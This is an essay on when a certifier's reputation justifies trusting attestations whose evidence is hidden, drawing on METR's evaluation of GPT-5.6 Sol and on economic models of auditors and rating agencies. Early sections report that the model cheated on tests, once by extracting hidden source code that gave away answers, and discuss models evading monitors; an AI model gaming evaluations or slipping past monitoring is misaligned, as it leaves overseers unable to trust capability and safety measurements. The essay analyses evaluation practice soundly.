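# Certifier reputation as the ground for trusting attestations whose evidence is hidden

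## What does a reader rely on when the evidence behind an attestation is hidden?

A certifier is an outside party that examines a company or its products and publishes a conclusion, called an attestation, for others to rely on. Accounting firms do this for a company's books, rating agencies for bonds, and laboratories for toasters. Attestations exist because most readers lack the time, skill or access to carry out the examination themselves. The certifier has often seen ledgers, source code or internal memos that it is not allowed to share. Evidence that an attestation rests on but its readers cannot inspect is hidden evidence. Readers who cannot check the work have to rely on the certifier, and the usual argument for doing so is that the certifier has a good reputation and would not want to lose it. Economists have long studied how strong this argument is for auditors and credit rating agencies,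 and the same question now arises for organisations that test advanced AI models.

In June, METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that illustrates the problem such a reader faces. METR concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible and fell short of "Critical", the top level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

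METR had tried to measure this directly using its usual metric, the time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, and the result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it and which METR did not include in the post.

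A reader who accepts that conclusion relies on METR to be honest, both about OpenAI having shared such scores and about how METR interpreted them. The reader also relies on METR's competence, because getting from a set of scores to "not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art" takes judgement, and an honest evaluator can misjudge. Finally, the reader relies on METR having seen enough. OpenAI gave it the finished model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw written-out reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. METR itself wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because that takes deep access to a developer's internal systems.

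Finally, the reader has to assume that the published report leaves out nothing decisive from the analysis. OpenAI required review and approval of the post. METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI would look only for confidential material, and reported that it changed no conclusion or takeaway as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Much smaller cuts raise the same difficulty. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato wrote that it had redacted details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this affected the conclusions, which is quite possibly true, but only people who have seen the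 redacted material can check.

Readers who can't see the evidence rely on the certifier being honest and competent, having seen enough of the evidence, and having its text published intact. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, an honest and expert certifier will still mislead readers if the company did not show it the relevant files. A good reputation mainly supports trust in the certifier's honesty and competence. The company largely determines how much the certifier sees and what remains in the text after review.

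Doubts about a certifier's honesty usually start with who pays it. In an issuer-pays arrangement, the company being examined chooses and pays its own certifier. Company audits mostly work this way, and a new round of AI audits apparently will too. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. In an investor-pays arrangement, the users of the attestation pay for it. The term comes from the bond market, where the users are investors, but it also fits subscribers who pay for a consumer magazine's dishwasher tests. METR fits neither description, because it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though AI companies do give it access to their models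 and tokens (in effect, free usage), as METR explains in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

A certifier is captured when it gives a better attestation than the evidence warrants in return for money, future business or continued access. Access is included because a company can withdraw it as easily as a fee. Honest error is not capture, although the two may look identical from outside.

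### Search, experience and credence goods

Whether an overgenerous attestation eventually harms the certifier depends on what its readers can learn afterwards. Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson, in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), distinguished search goods, such as a shirt the shopper can try on before paying, from experience goods, such as a restaurant meal the diner has to eat to judge. Michael Darby and Edi Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. After a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs, for example, the owner still doesn't know whether the old part would have lasted another five years.

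The difference affects how buyers punish bad quality. A restaurant with bad food loses its customers fairly quickly, but a mechanic who replaces working parts can spend a whole career with grateful customers who recommend him to their friends.

Most attestations with hidden evidence are hard to check against later events, though some are easier. If a company collapses a month after an auditor passes its accounts, readers quickly learn something about the auditor. The same is true if a certifier states that a model cannot perform some task and users then watch it perform the task. Statements about small risks are much harder to test. Suppose a certifier puts the yearly chance of some disaster at 1% when the true figure is 10%. A year without a disaster has a 99% chance under the certifier's figure and a 90% chance under the true one, so it is only 1.1 times as likely if the certifier is right.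 Even ten such years in a row are only about 2.6 times as likely, which gives a suspicious reader little reason to become less suspicious. A single disaster wouldn't settle the matter either, because events with a 1% chance do happen.

### Stating a fact and stating a verdict

When later experience won't show whether an attestation was right, a lot depends on how much of the reasoning the certifier discloses. Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of report. In the first, the certifier states a plain fact that readers cannot verify, such as that a model slipped past a monitor in 14 of 20 attempts. Readers have to believe that the certifier isn't lying, but they can work out for themselves what the fact implies. In the second, the certifier says only that things look fine given some private facts. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though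 he doesn't intend the term as an accusation and expects to replace it because it sounds like one. His test is whether the conclusion relied on facts that the report leaves out.

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation only partly passes that test. METR published all three time-horizon estimates and explained how it got each one, so a reader can dispute them. But the verdict relied on scores that the reader can't see. METR sometimes makes the test easier to apply. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns a risk report by Anthropic, the reviewers tried to mark where non-public evidence had informed their conclusions.

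Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sets nearly the same limit on trust. Ajeya Cotra works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not outright lying, but as far as possible should not have to trust their judgement calls. Part of the argument is that if an evaluator examined a company and reported only an overall judgement, hardly anyone could tell whether it had investigated well, and companies could more easily get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Cotra admits that practice falls short of this ideal. METR's report on an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has an appendix on methods, but METR did not publish its prompts or its code.

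Shlegeris also distinguishes the developer's secrets from the assessor's own. A firm that probes a developer's computer security learns things the developer wants to keep private, and so did METR when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. When METR or the UK's AI Security Institute tests a model for dangerous capabilities, the secrets belong to the tester. Some assessments involve neither kind of secret, such as the public scorecards from AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute. Shlegeris classifies thirteen existing and proposed types of assessment this way and lists none as involving both kinds. He also observes that only assessors who generate new facts have secrets of their own, while those who analyse existing evidence withhold the developer's secrets or nothing.

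The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation seems to involve both kinds of hidden evidence, since METR used its own tests and OpenAI's unpublished scores. This is awkward for a reader because the two kinds carry different risks. An assessor that keeps its own test material secret could still show it to a rival assessor and invite criticism. When the secrets are the developer's, the party deciding what the public may see has an interest in the verdict.

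### Why evidence stays hidden, and what it costs

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing everything cannot work for the most advanced AI systems, because many details of safety and security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose that auditors examine private information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, as auditors in other industries do. The strength of their argument depends on why the information is secret.

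Trade secrets are the weakest reason for hiding evidence, from the reader's side. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, and worry that evaluators working inside the company could carry its secrets to competitors. The worry is reasonable, but a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. The overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a new training method might be both a company's main advantage and the main reason to worry about its model. White (2026), answering a British parliamentary committee for Anthropic, accepted that such redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

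Security is a better reason for withholding evidence, because a description of an unrepaired weakness helps thieves as well as readers. It also justifies secrecy inside the certifier. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Colleagues who do not know about a project cannot object to its findings, so the reader presumably loses some internal criticism as well as external criticism.

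When an evaluation tests for misuse, the evidence is itself dangerous. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of test sets with detailed questions and answers on making weapons or conducting cyberattacks. A full account of successful jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, would likewise teach the public how to carry them out. Without such details, a reader cannot tell whether the questions were hard or the attackers skilled, and a finding that a model resisted attack means little if the attack was weak. ISED suggests that evaluators describe how they built and validated the test, perhaps with some invented examples, and give the sensitive findings to developers and trusted government bodies.

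Evaluators also need to withhold test questions, because published ones can end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then mean very little. ISED thinks that only withholding a large share of the questions reduces this risk substantially, since developers can use the released ones to generate similar ones. This secrecy helps the reader by keeping the scores meaningful, but it also prevents outsiders from spotting a faulty question or repeating the measurement. Small decisions about scoring can also change the result enormously. If METR had published only the 11-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, nobody outside would have known that another way of counting gave more than 270 hours.

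Much of what readers aren't told falls under none of these reasons. *Audit Cards*, a 2025 analysis of existing AI evaluation reports, found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the type of access they had. A reader would use these facts to judge whether the auditors were competent and had enough access, and publishing them would rarely reveal a secret.

A certifier can also refuse hidden evidence and judge a company only on what is public, but it then has to decide how to treat missing information. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it, and that some people at Google DeepMind thought the rating less credible as a result. If the certifier makes its best guess instead, any company doing surprisingly badly is better off disclosing nothing. This is a good reason to let someone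 inspect a company from the inside, even if they cannot repeat everything they saw.

### Reputation as a record and as a stake

A certifier's "good reputation" can mean its record or its stake. Its record is evidence that its past attestations were accurate. Its stake is what it would lose if readers caught it in a falsehood, including clients, income and people's trust. A house surveyor who retires on Friday after thirty years of sound reports has an excellent record but almost no stake. A newly qualified surveyor with a loan to repay and a career ahead has a lot to lose but few past reports to judge by.

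A track record is evidence of skill as well as honesty, but only to the extent that someone checked the work. Thirty years without complaints is strong evidence for a restaurant because diners can judge their meals, but a seller of credence goods may have the same record only because customers can't judge the quality of what they bought, even after using it.

A stake gives the certifier a reason to be honest next time, and probably to take care, but it doesn't make the certifier skilled or give it access to files the company withholds. The stake can also shrink while the certifier's record stays spotless, for instance when one client comes to provide most of its income. Certifiers can also have something to lose by displeasing the companies they certify. Shlegeris notes that Redwood depends little on official relationships with AI developers, so losing them would be disappointing but wouldn't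 threaten its survival. A certifier that depends on such relationships has to weigh the company's displeasure now against its readers' displeasure later, which matters only to the extent that the certifier expects readers to find out.

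## When does the fear of losing its name keep a certifier honest?

Suppose a certifier earns a profit of π a year, and a client offers it an extra b for one false attestation. If the certifier accepts, there is a probability q, the exposure probability, that the truth later comes out and readers blame the certifier. Suppose also that nobody hires the certifier again after exposure, and that it cares only about money.

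Whether it should take the bribe depends on what its future is worth today. Economists describe this with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year. A dollar that arrives in two years is then worth δ², and so on. The certifier earns this year's profit either way, so what it puts at risk is δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on forever, which adds up to δπ/(1−δ). It loses this sum with probability q, so honesty pays when

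b ≤ qδπ/(1−δ).

With a yearly profit of $10 million and a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the certifier's future profits are worth $90 million. If the chance of exposure is 50%, it is better off refusing any bribe up to $45 million. If the chance is 1%, that limit falls to $0.9 million. The certifier may have the same clients, fees, spotless record and admiration from readers in both cases, but in the second, a bribe one-fiftieth as large is enough to corrupt it.

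Slow exposure also weakens the deterrent. If readers were certain to find out but the certifier kept its business until the tenth year, it would lose about $35 million in today's money instead of $90 million.

The limit stays the same if the client offers the bribe every year, provided that each false attestation has a separate chance of exposure. It changes if a single event would expose many false attestations at once, because the first lie already puts the whole business at risk and further lies don't add to that risk. If fifty clients each offer $1 million, and there is a 50% chance that one scandal reveals everything, the certifier could easily refuse any one of them, but together they offer $50 million against an expected loss of $45 million.

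A certifier can gain from a false attestation simply by skipping work, even if no one pays it to lie. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, mentions a German laboratory that carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease, mainly to cut costs. The government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle.

### Why a good name has to be profitable

A certifier that earns nothing from its good name has no financial reason to protect it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked this out for sellers in general. They assumed that managers place no value on honesty and that customers tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them by the next period (q = 1 in the notation above).

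In a perfectly competitive market, the price of a good product just covers its cost, so an honest firm has no future profit to lose and will cheat. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality. They get good quality only if they pay a premium large enough that the firm would rather keep earning it than cheat once. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" and note that Adam Smith had already attributed goldsmiths' high wages to the trust customers had to place in them.

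Klein and Leffler argue that new firms attracted by such a premium can't compete it away by charging less, because customers take a low price as a sign that the firm will cheat. Instead, firms compete by spending on things that would be worthless if they closed, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. After these costs the firms make only a normal return, but they still have a lot to lose. So a certifier can have a stake without being unusually rich, but it needs income that would stop if readers left and costs it couldn't recover by shutting down.

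The required premium depends on the exposure probability, q. In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (working paper 1980, journal article 1983), Shapiro derived a price at which a seller has no reason to cut quality and trade on its reputation. For a certifier, the fee must at least cover the cost of a careful examination plus r/q times the savings from a careless one, where r is the interest rate. This rearranges the inequality above to give the profit that honesty requires.

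Suppose a careful examination costs $100,000, a careless one costs $20,000 and the interest rate is 10%. If readers always notice carelessness, a fee of $108,000 is enough to keep the certifier careful. If they notice it once in a hundred times, the fee has to be $900,000, and most clients would presumably choose not to be certified at that price.

*Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (2018) found that auditors who charged more across the board did better audits, while an unusually high fee on a single engagement was not associated with better work. This may be because a general premium gives the auditor more to lose, while a premium from one client makes the auditor more dependent on that client. It could also be that better auditors simply charge more.

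### When the bribe is the client's own business

Clients rarely need to offer a bribe, because they can threaten to leave. Let s be the client share, the fraction of the certifier's future profit that comes from this client. If the certifier refuses to give a false attestation and the client leaves, it keeps 1−s of its future profit. If it gives in, it keeps everything unless readers find out, so on average it keeps 1−q. Honesty pays when

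s ≤ q.

If exposure would destroy only a fraction L of the business, the condition becomes s ≤ qL. For example, if the chance of exposure is 20% and half the clients would then leave, the certifier has no financial reason to be dishonest for any client worth up to 10% of its future profit.

Profit and the discount factor do not appear in this version. Doubling the size of every client doubles both what the certifier would lose from exposure and what it would lose by refusing a client, so its incentive to be honest stays the same. Adding clients of the same size strengthens that incentive, because each client becomes a smaller share of the certifier's business.

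This is a simplification, and some of its assumptions matter a good deal:

- The client is certain to leave after a refusal. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the certifier can afford to refuse a client twice as large.
- One false attestation keeps the client for good. If the client instead demands a new one every year, and each carries its own 1% chance of exposure, then at δ = 0.9 the certifier can afford to refuse a client worth up to about 9% of its profit, instead of 1%.
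- Exposure costs the certifier only its future business. Lawsuits and fines would add to the loss, and so would the conscience of the people who sign.
- The chance of exposure is the same for every client, although a scandal at a famous company is probably harder to hide.

The economist Linda DeAngelo applied this reasoning to auditors in two 1981 papers, which *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises and criticises. DeAngelo assumed that later audits are cheaper because the auditor already knows the client. Auditors therefore compete for a new client by pricing the first audit below cost, and recover the loss through higher margins in later years. An auditor that loses the client early never recovers its investment, so the client has some power over it. But an auditor caught cheating for one client could also lose the margins it earns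 on all the others. DeAngelo called these margins a "collateral bond" against cheating, and concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones.

Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall with experience in this way, and they found the argument vague about competence. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, quotes DeAngelo's definition of audit quality as the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounts and report it. Having many other clients to lose mainly affects whether the auditor reports a breach.

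A client's share of income also depends on whether one looks at the whole firm or a local office. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied the Big Five audit firms, using each client's sales as a stand-in for its fees. The largest client of each firm made up less than 0.2% of the sales that the firm audited. But local offices signed the contracts and wrote the audit reports, and the average client made up about 8% of the sales that its office audited.

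Reynolds and Francis then tested whether offices were more lenient with their bigger clients. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, auditors had warned that 224 might not survive the next year. Clients that were large for their office were more likely to get such a warning, which is the opposite of what dependence on fees would predict. Reynolds and Francis argue that a bad audit of a large client does more damage to the auditor's name and brings bigger lawsuits, so q and L may rise along with s. The result is reassuring, but the test compares large clients with small ones and assumes that auditors reported honestly on the small ones, so it would not detect an office that was too lenient with everybody.

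Even the office may be too large a unit. In a later lecture, Francis argued that the team led by an individual partner matters more for audit quality than the firm and the office combined. For a partner with two large clients, s could be about a half.

Enforcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is only a rough guide to whether q could be that high. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misreporting, or 17%, and was less likely to do so when the auditor was one of the largest firms. Some of the auditors were surely innocent, which makes 17% too low for the guilty ones, but the 533 cases leave out undiscovered misreporting, which makes it too high. If the true figure were 17% and exposure ended an auditor's career, an office could afford to refuse an 8% client, but the partner with two clients could not afford to refuse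 either.

### Strausz's certifier

So far we have taken the certifier's profit as given. Strausz (2005) models both the profit and the bribe as depending on the fee the certifier charges.

In each period one producer arrives with a single item to sell and then leaves for good. The item's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and buyers would pay that number if they knew it. Only the producer knows it before the sale, and buyers learn it by using the item. Without a certifier, every item sells for the average, 0.5. A certifier can discover the quality at a cost c and publish it for a fee p.

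Suppose testing costs nothing and the fee is 0.25. Producers with quality above 0.5 pay for a certificate, and the rest sell without one. Buyers know this, so they pay 0.25 for an uncertified item, the average quality between 0 and 0.5. A producer at exactly 0.5 nets 0.25 either way. Half of all producers pay the fee, so the certifier earns 0.125 per period on average, and no other fee would earn it more. In general, if the fee is p and testing costs c, the uncertified price is p and the certifier's average profit is (1−2p)(p−c).

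The certifier can also offer to skip the test and award a perfect 1 in return for a bribe. A producer who would otherwise sell uncertified for 0.25 gains 0.75 from this and will pay up to that amount. Buyers discover the lie as soon as they use the item and never trust the certifier again. The certifier does better by staying honest if 0.75 ≤ 0.125δ/(1−δ), which requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.857. Strausz also allows for bribes that lose value in transfer, as when a client pays with other contracts instead of cash. If only half the value reaches the certifier, a discount factor of 0.75 is enough.

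Strausz found that a monopolist certifier can stay honest more easily if it charges slightly more than the profit-maximizing fee, even though it then has less profit to lose. Raising the fee to 0.293 reduces profit only from 0.125 to about 0.121, but it leads some fairly good producers to go without a certificate. The price of uncertified items therefore rises to 0.293, the largest bribe falls to 0.707, and the required discount factor drops to 0.854. With these numbers the effect is tiny, and the cost of testing matters far more. If each test costs 0.2, honest work leaves so little profit that the certifier needs a discount factor of at least 0.934 even at the best possible fee.

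In the model, it is also easier for a single certifier to stay honest. If two certifiers split the market equally at a fee of 0.25, each has half as much future profit to lose, but a dishonest producer will still pay 0.75 for a false certificate. Each certifier now needs a discount factor of 0.923 to stay honest. Certifiers that compete on price undercut each other down to the lowest fee at which buyers can still believe in an honest certifier. At that fee, only a certifier with the whole market earns enough to stay honest. Strausz notes that real certification markets tend to be highly concentrated.

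The same reasoning explains why producers use an outside certifier instead of building their own reputations. If ten producers take turns selling, each sells only once every ten periods and needs a discount factor of about 0.96 to stay honest about its own goods. A certifier that serves all ten can take only one bribe at a time, and taking it risks the future fees from all of them.

That last assumption seems to be the weakest part of the argument. Buyers in the model catch a lie immediately, so the certifier can't sell a second one. If lies take years to surface, a large certifier can collect bribes from many clients before anyone notices. The model also has an endless supply of new producers, none of them important to the certifier. But in an industry of five equal companies, even a monopolist certifier depends on each for 20% of its profit.

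After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit. Strausz warned that this could make auditors easier to capture, because it reduces the future income they would lose. That is true of consulting income that would disappear after a scandal, but consulting for the client under audit also raises that client's share of the auditor's profit. This second effect can't appear in a model where each client comes only once.

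### An honest certifier may still tell readers very little

Strausz's certifier publishes the exact quality of everything it tests. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, asked what a perfectly honest monopoly certifier would choose to publish if it could commit to a rule in advance. In a class of markets, it would reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and still capture a large share of the gains.

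Strausz's producers can illustrate why. Suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to every item that meets a standard of zero, which they all do. If buyers assume that an item without a certificate is worthless, every producer needs one. Certified items then sell for the average quality, 0.5, and the certifier can charge nearly all of that. It earns about 0.5 per period, four times what it earned by publishing exact qualities. Its reputation is safe because it never makes a false statement. Yet buyers know no more than they did without a certifier, and producers lose nearly all their revenue to the fee.

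Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. A single certifier has less reason to be informative, although by Strausz's result it finds it easier to be honest.

Vagueness can also help keep a certifier honest. In Pollrich and Wagner's model in *Informational opacity and honest certification* (2013), a producer would pay less for a false certificate if certificates were less precise. In Strausz's example, a false perfect score was worth 0.75 to a producer. If the certifier announced only whether quality was above 0.5, certified items would sell for 0.75 on average and uncertified ones for 0.25, so a false pass would be worth only 0.5. Pollrich and Wagner conclude that banning vague certificates could destroy some markets, because a certifier with little future profit can stay honest only by issuing imprecise certificates.

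*Coarse Grades* points out that certifiers that award pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. A reader can't easily tell whether such a certifier is limiting the temptation to cheat or just charging for a certificate that conveys very little information, though one clue is how many applicants fail.

Lizzeri's result depends on the certifier being able to discover quality for itself. Corrao studies certifiers that must rely on what the certified party reports, and finds that a simple pass mark is no longer best for them. They do better with much more detailed ratings that leave some of the gains to the certified party.

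### Bad luck, naive readers and short futures

In all of these models a certifier loses its name only if it has cheated. In reality a careful certifier can pass a sound company that then fails through bad luck. Let e be the chance that readers blame an honest certifier anyway. Honesty now pays when

b ≤ δ(q−e)π/(1−δ(1−e)).

Only the difference between q and e deters cheating, because the certifier faces the risk e whether or not it cheats. Future business is also worth less, since even an honest certifier may lose it. In the earlier example with q = 0.5, a 10% chance of undeserved blame lowers the largest bribe the certifier would refuse from $45 million to about $19 million. If readers blame honest and dishonest certifiers equally often, the deterrent disappears. Readers could be more forgiving, but then a dishonest certifier would also lose less.

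In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Rogerson (1983) considered buyers who can judge quality only imperfectly even after using a product. Good firms still ended up with more customers, because fewer of their customers left dissatisfied and word of mouth brought in new ones. Luck tends to average out over many customers, so this result is somewhat reassuring if a certifier issues thousands of attestations a year, but much less so if it issues five.

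Some investors would keep relying on a certifier even if they knew its ratings were inaccurate. In *Credit Rating Industry*, a survey of the economic theory, Jeon and Lovo (2013) call investors naive if they pay more for a highly rated bond regardless of the rating's accuracy. Doing so can be sensible, because regulations have long required banks, insurers and some funds to hold bonds with good ratings. A rating can therefore be worth paying for even if nobody believes it, which is why some scholars describe rating agencies as sellers of "regulatory licenses". Jeon and Lovo cite a study of Dominion Bond Rating Service, whose ratings began to affect what borrowers paid after the SEC recognised the agency in 2003. The effect was strongest around the grade on which many regulations depend.

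Naive readers and readers bound by such rules make L small. If 80% of a certifier's business would survive a scandal, then even with a 50% chance of exposure it would expect to lose money by refusing a client worth more than 10% of its profit. Such rules also weaken the case for monopoly. In Strausz's model, buyers who stop trusting the only certifier ignore its certificates, but where the law requires a certificate, a company must still use the only firm that issues them.

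A certifier also has less to lose if it may soon close. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each year, its effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and its future business is worth about $26 million instead of $90 million. A known closing date is worse, because in the last year the certifier has no future business to protect and so it cheats. Readers expect this and won't pay for its attestations that year, which leaves it nothing to protect in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Klein and Leffler point out that this reasoning fails if nobody knows the date. Customers then accept that a firm may be in its last year, and may still find it worth paying for promised quality. Klein and Leffler also assume that a firm caught cheating can't start again in the same industry under a new name.

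New certifiers have a related problem. Jeon and Lovo's survey includes a model of their own in which a new rating agency must reach a certain level of reputation by a deadline or close. Readers can't trust the agency to report what it finds, because it needs good results quickly. Its ratings are only weakly related to its evidence, so the public never learns how good the agency is. An established agency may instead be tempted to exploit the trust it has built up, as in a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet.

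### A checklist for readers

Readers who cannot see the evidence can often still learn about the certifier's situation. Its reputation can replace inspection as a reason to trust its honesty if most of the following conditions hold and none fails badly.

1. The attestation is specific enough to be wrong, and some applicants fail.
2. If it is wrong, events will probably show this while the people who signed it still have careers to lose.
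3. Readers can usually tell a dishonest attestation from an unlucky one.
4. The certifier earns a margin on honest work that it could not easily earn elsewhere.
5. No client's share of future business is larger than qL, for the firm or for the team that writes the attestation.
6. Readers are free to ignore the certifier after a scandal, and no law sends clients back to it.
7. A single event is unlikely to expose many false attestations at once.
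8. The certifier expects to be in business for a long time, has no urgent need for a quick success, and could not reopen under another name.

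## Can protecting a good name make a certifier less truthful?

In the inequalities above, a certifier that is tempted to lie holds back because exposure would damage its reputation. But protecting a reputation sometimes means hiding the truth. *Market Power and Reputational Concerns in the Ratings Industry* (Mariano, 2012) quotes a 2008 SEC report about a committee at one rating agency that knew the agency had rated almost a dozen securities with a faulty model. The committee left the ratings in place for several months, and its members took into account the agency's interest in keeping the error quiet. Economists have found subtler versions of this problem, most of which can arise without a bribe.

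### Agreeing with what everyone already thinks

*Do Reputational Concerns Lead to Reliable Ratings?* (Mariano, 2008) presents an earlier version of the model, in which an agency must rate a project good or bad. The public already has an opinion of the project, and the agency also runs a private test. A strong agency's test is always right, while a weak agency's is sometimes wrong. Investors don't know whether the agency is strong or weak, and its reputation is the probability they give to its being strong. Because a strong agency never makes mistakes, a single visible mistake reveals that the agency is weak.

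Suppose the public thinks a system is 95% likely to be safe, and a weak certifier's test, which is right 80% of the time, comes back "unsafe". Out of 1,000 such systems, 50 are dangerous and the test flags 40 of them, but it also flags 190 of the 950 safe ones. So about 17% of the 230 flagged systems are dangerous, more than three times the share the public expects, but a certifier that calls a flagged system "safe" will still be right 83% of the time.

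A certifier that cared only about being right would also say "safe" if it had to choose one word. The harm comes from leaving out the probability of danger. If releasing a dangerous system does ten times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good, release is worthwhile at a 5% chance of danger but not at 17%.

Reputation gives the weak certifier little reason to mention the difference. Suppose readers think there is a 55% chance that the certifier is strong, and they expect weak certifiers always to say "safe". If it correctly says "safe", its reputation stays at 55%. If it correctly says "unsafe", its reputation rises to 100%, because readers expect only a strong certifier to say that. If it is wrong either way, its reputation falls to zero. With a 17% chance of danger, saying "safe" gives it an average reputation of about 45%, compared with about 17% for "unsafe", so it says "safe"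 whatever its test shows. It would say "unsafe" only if the chance of danger were above about 35%. With a starting reputation of 90%, that threshold rises to about 47%, so a certifier with a better reputation needs stronger evidence before it will contradict the public.

Hidden evidence makes this much worse, because readers who see only "safe" can't tell a certifier whose test agreed with public opinion from one that ignored its test. Readers may also be reassured when several certifiers agree, even if the system is almost certainly dangerous. Suppose five weak certifiers test the same system independently and all five tests come back "unsafe". The combined results put the chance of danger at about 98%, but each certifier knows only its own result, which puts the chance at 17%, and each publishes "safe".

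Weak agencies can also be too harsh. In Mariano's 2008 model, investors won't fund a project with a bad rating, so nobody finds out whether it deserved one. A monopolist protecting its reputation may therefore give a project a bad rating even when public opinion and its own test results are both favourable. The same could happen with products that makers withdraw after a bad verdict.

Competition changes the bet but doesn't necessarily improve the ratings. In the 2012 model, an established agency profits only from its lead over newcomers, whose reputation is 50%. For the certifier in the example, a correct "safe" now preserves a lead of 5 points, while a correct "unsafe" would give it a lead of 50. Even with a 17% chance of being right, "unsafe" becomes worth trying some of the time. In the example, that would reveal a real warning. But Mariano assumes in this version that a weak agency's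 private information is no better than a coin toss, so a weak agency that contradicts the public is only gambling, and ratings become less accurate. If a bad rating would also prompt a second opinion from a newcomer, the established agency has a further reason to give a good rating.

To counter conformity, a certifier would have to publish its test result separately from its verdict, along with how often the test is wrong. Readers could then do the 17% calculation themselves, even if the test questions stayed secret. The certifier would have to promise this before running the test, since otherwise it could publish only the results that agreed with public opinion.

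### Looking strict to readers and lenient to clients

A certifier also has a reputation among its clients, who may want something quite different from what its readers want. *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel, 2015) models a rating agency that wants a public reputation for credibility among investors and a private reputation for leniency among issuers, the companies whose bonds it rates. It can have both because repeat issuers learn things about the agency that investors don't.

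Suppose the agency gives a company's bond a much better rating than it deserves. The company knows its own finances, so it sees immediately that the agency has been generous. Investors can't see this, because statements about small risks are hard to check against events. The agency has therefore impressed its client with very little damage to its public reputation.

A rating agency may inflate a rating without charging the client extra, because it hopes to attract future business. This works best when the same client will return with more to rate. Frenkel therefore expects inflated ratings in markets with few issuers. A certifier with thousands of small clients gains little by impressing one of them, unless the clients talk to each other. An evaluator of the most advanced AI models has only a handful of developers as potential clients, which is closer to the case where Frenkel expects inflation.

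In *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, Baghai and Becker found some evidence that leniency attracts clients. Standard & Poor's (S&P) lost its place in a large part of the market for rating bonds backed by commercial mortgages after a procedural mistake. It then eased its standards relative to other agencies and won back some of the business. Several agencies usually rate the same bond in this market, so better bonds are unlikely to explain S&P's more generous ratings. Some clients may have come back anyway as the mistake faded from memory. But if leniency did win them back, a certifier that has just lost its good name may be under particular pressure to be generous.

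A certifier may even want readers to think it less than perfectly accurate. In *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, Bouvard and Levy (2013) assume that sellers pay a fee upfront, so the certifier gains nothing immediately from passing a bad product. Suppose the fee is $10,000 and a certified product sells for $100,000. A seller whose product is worthless will apply if it has a 20% chance of being certified, because that chance is worth $20,000. If the certifier becomes more accurate and the chance falls to 5%, it is worth only $5,000, so the seller doesn't apply and the certifier loses the fee. Because greater accuracy attracts good sellers but deters bad ones, the certifier earns most with a reputation somewhere in between. A certifier whose reputation for accuracy is above that level has a reason to test less precisely.

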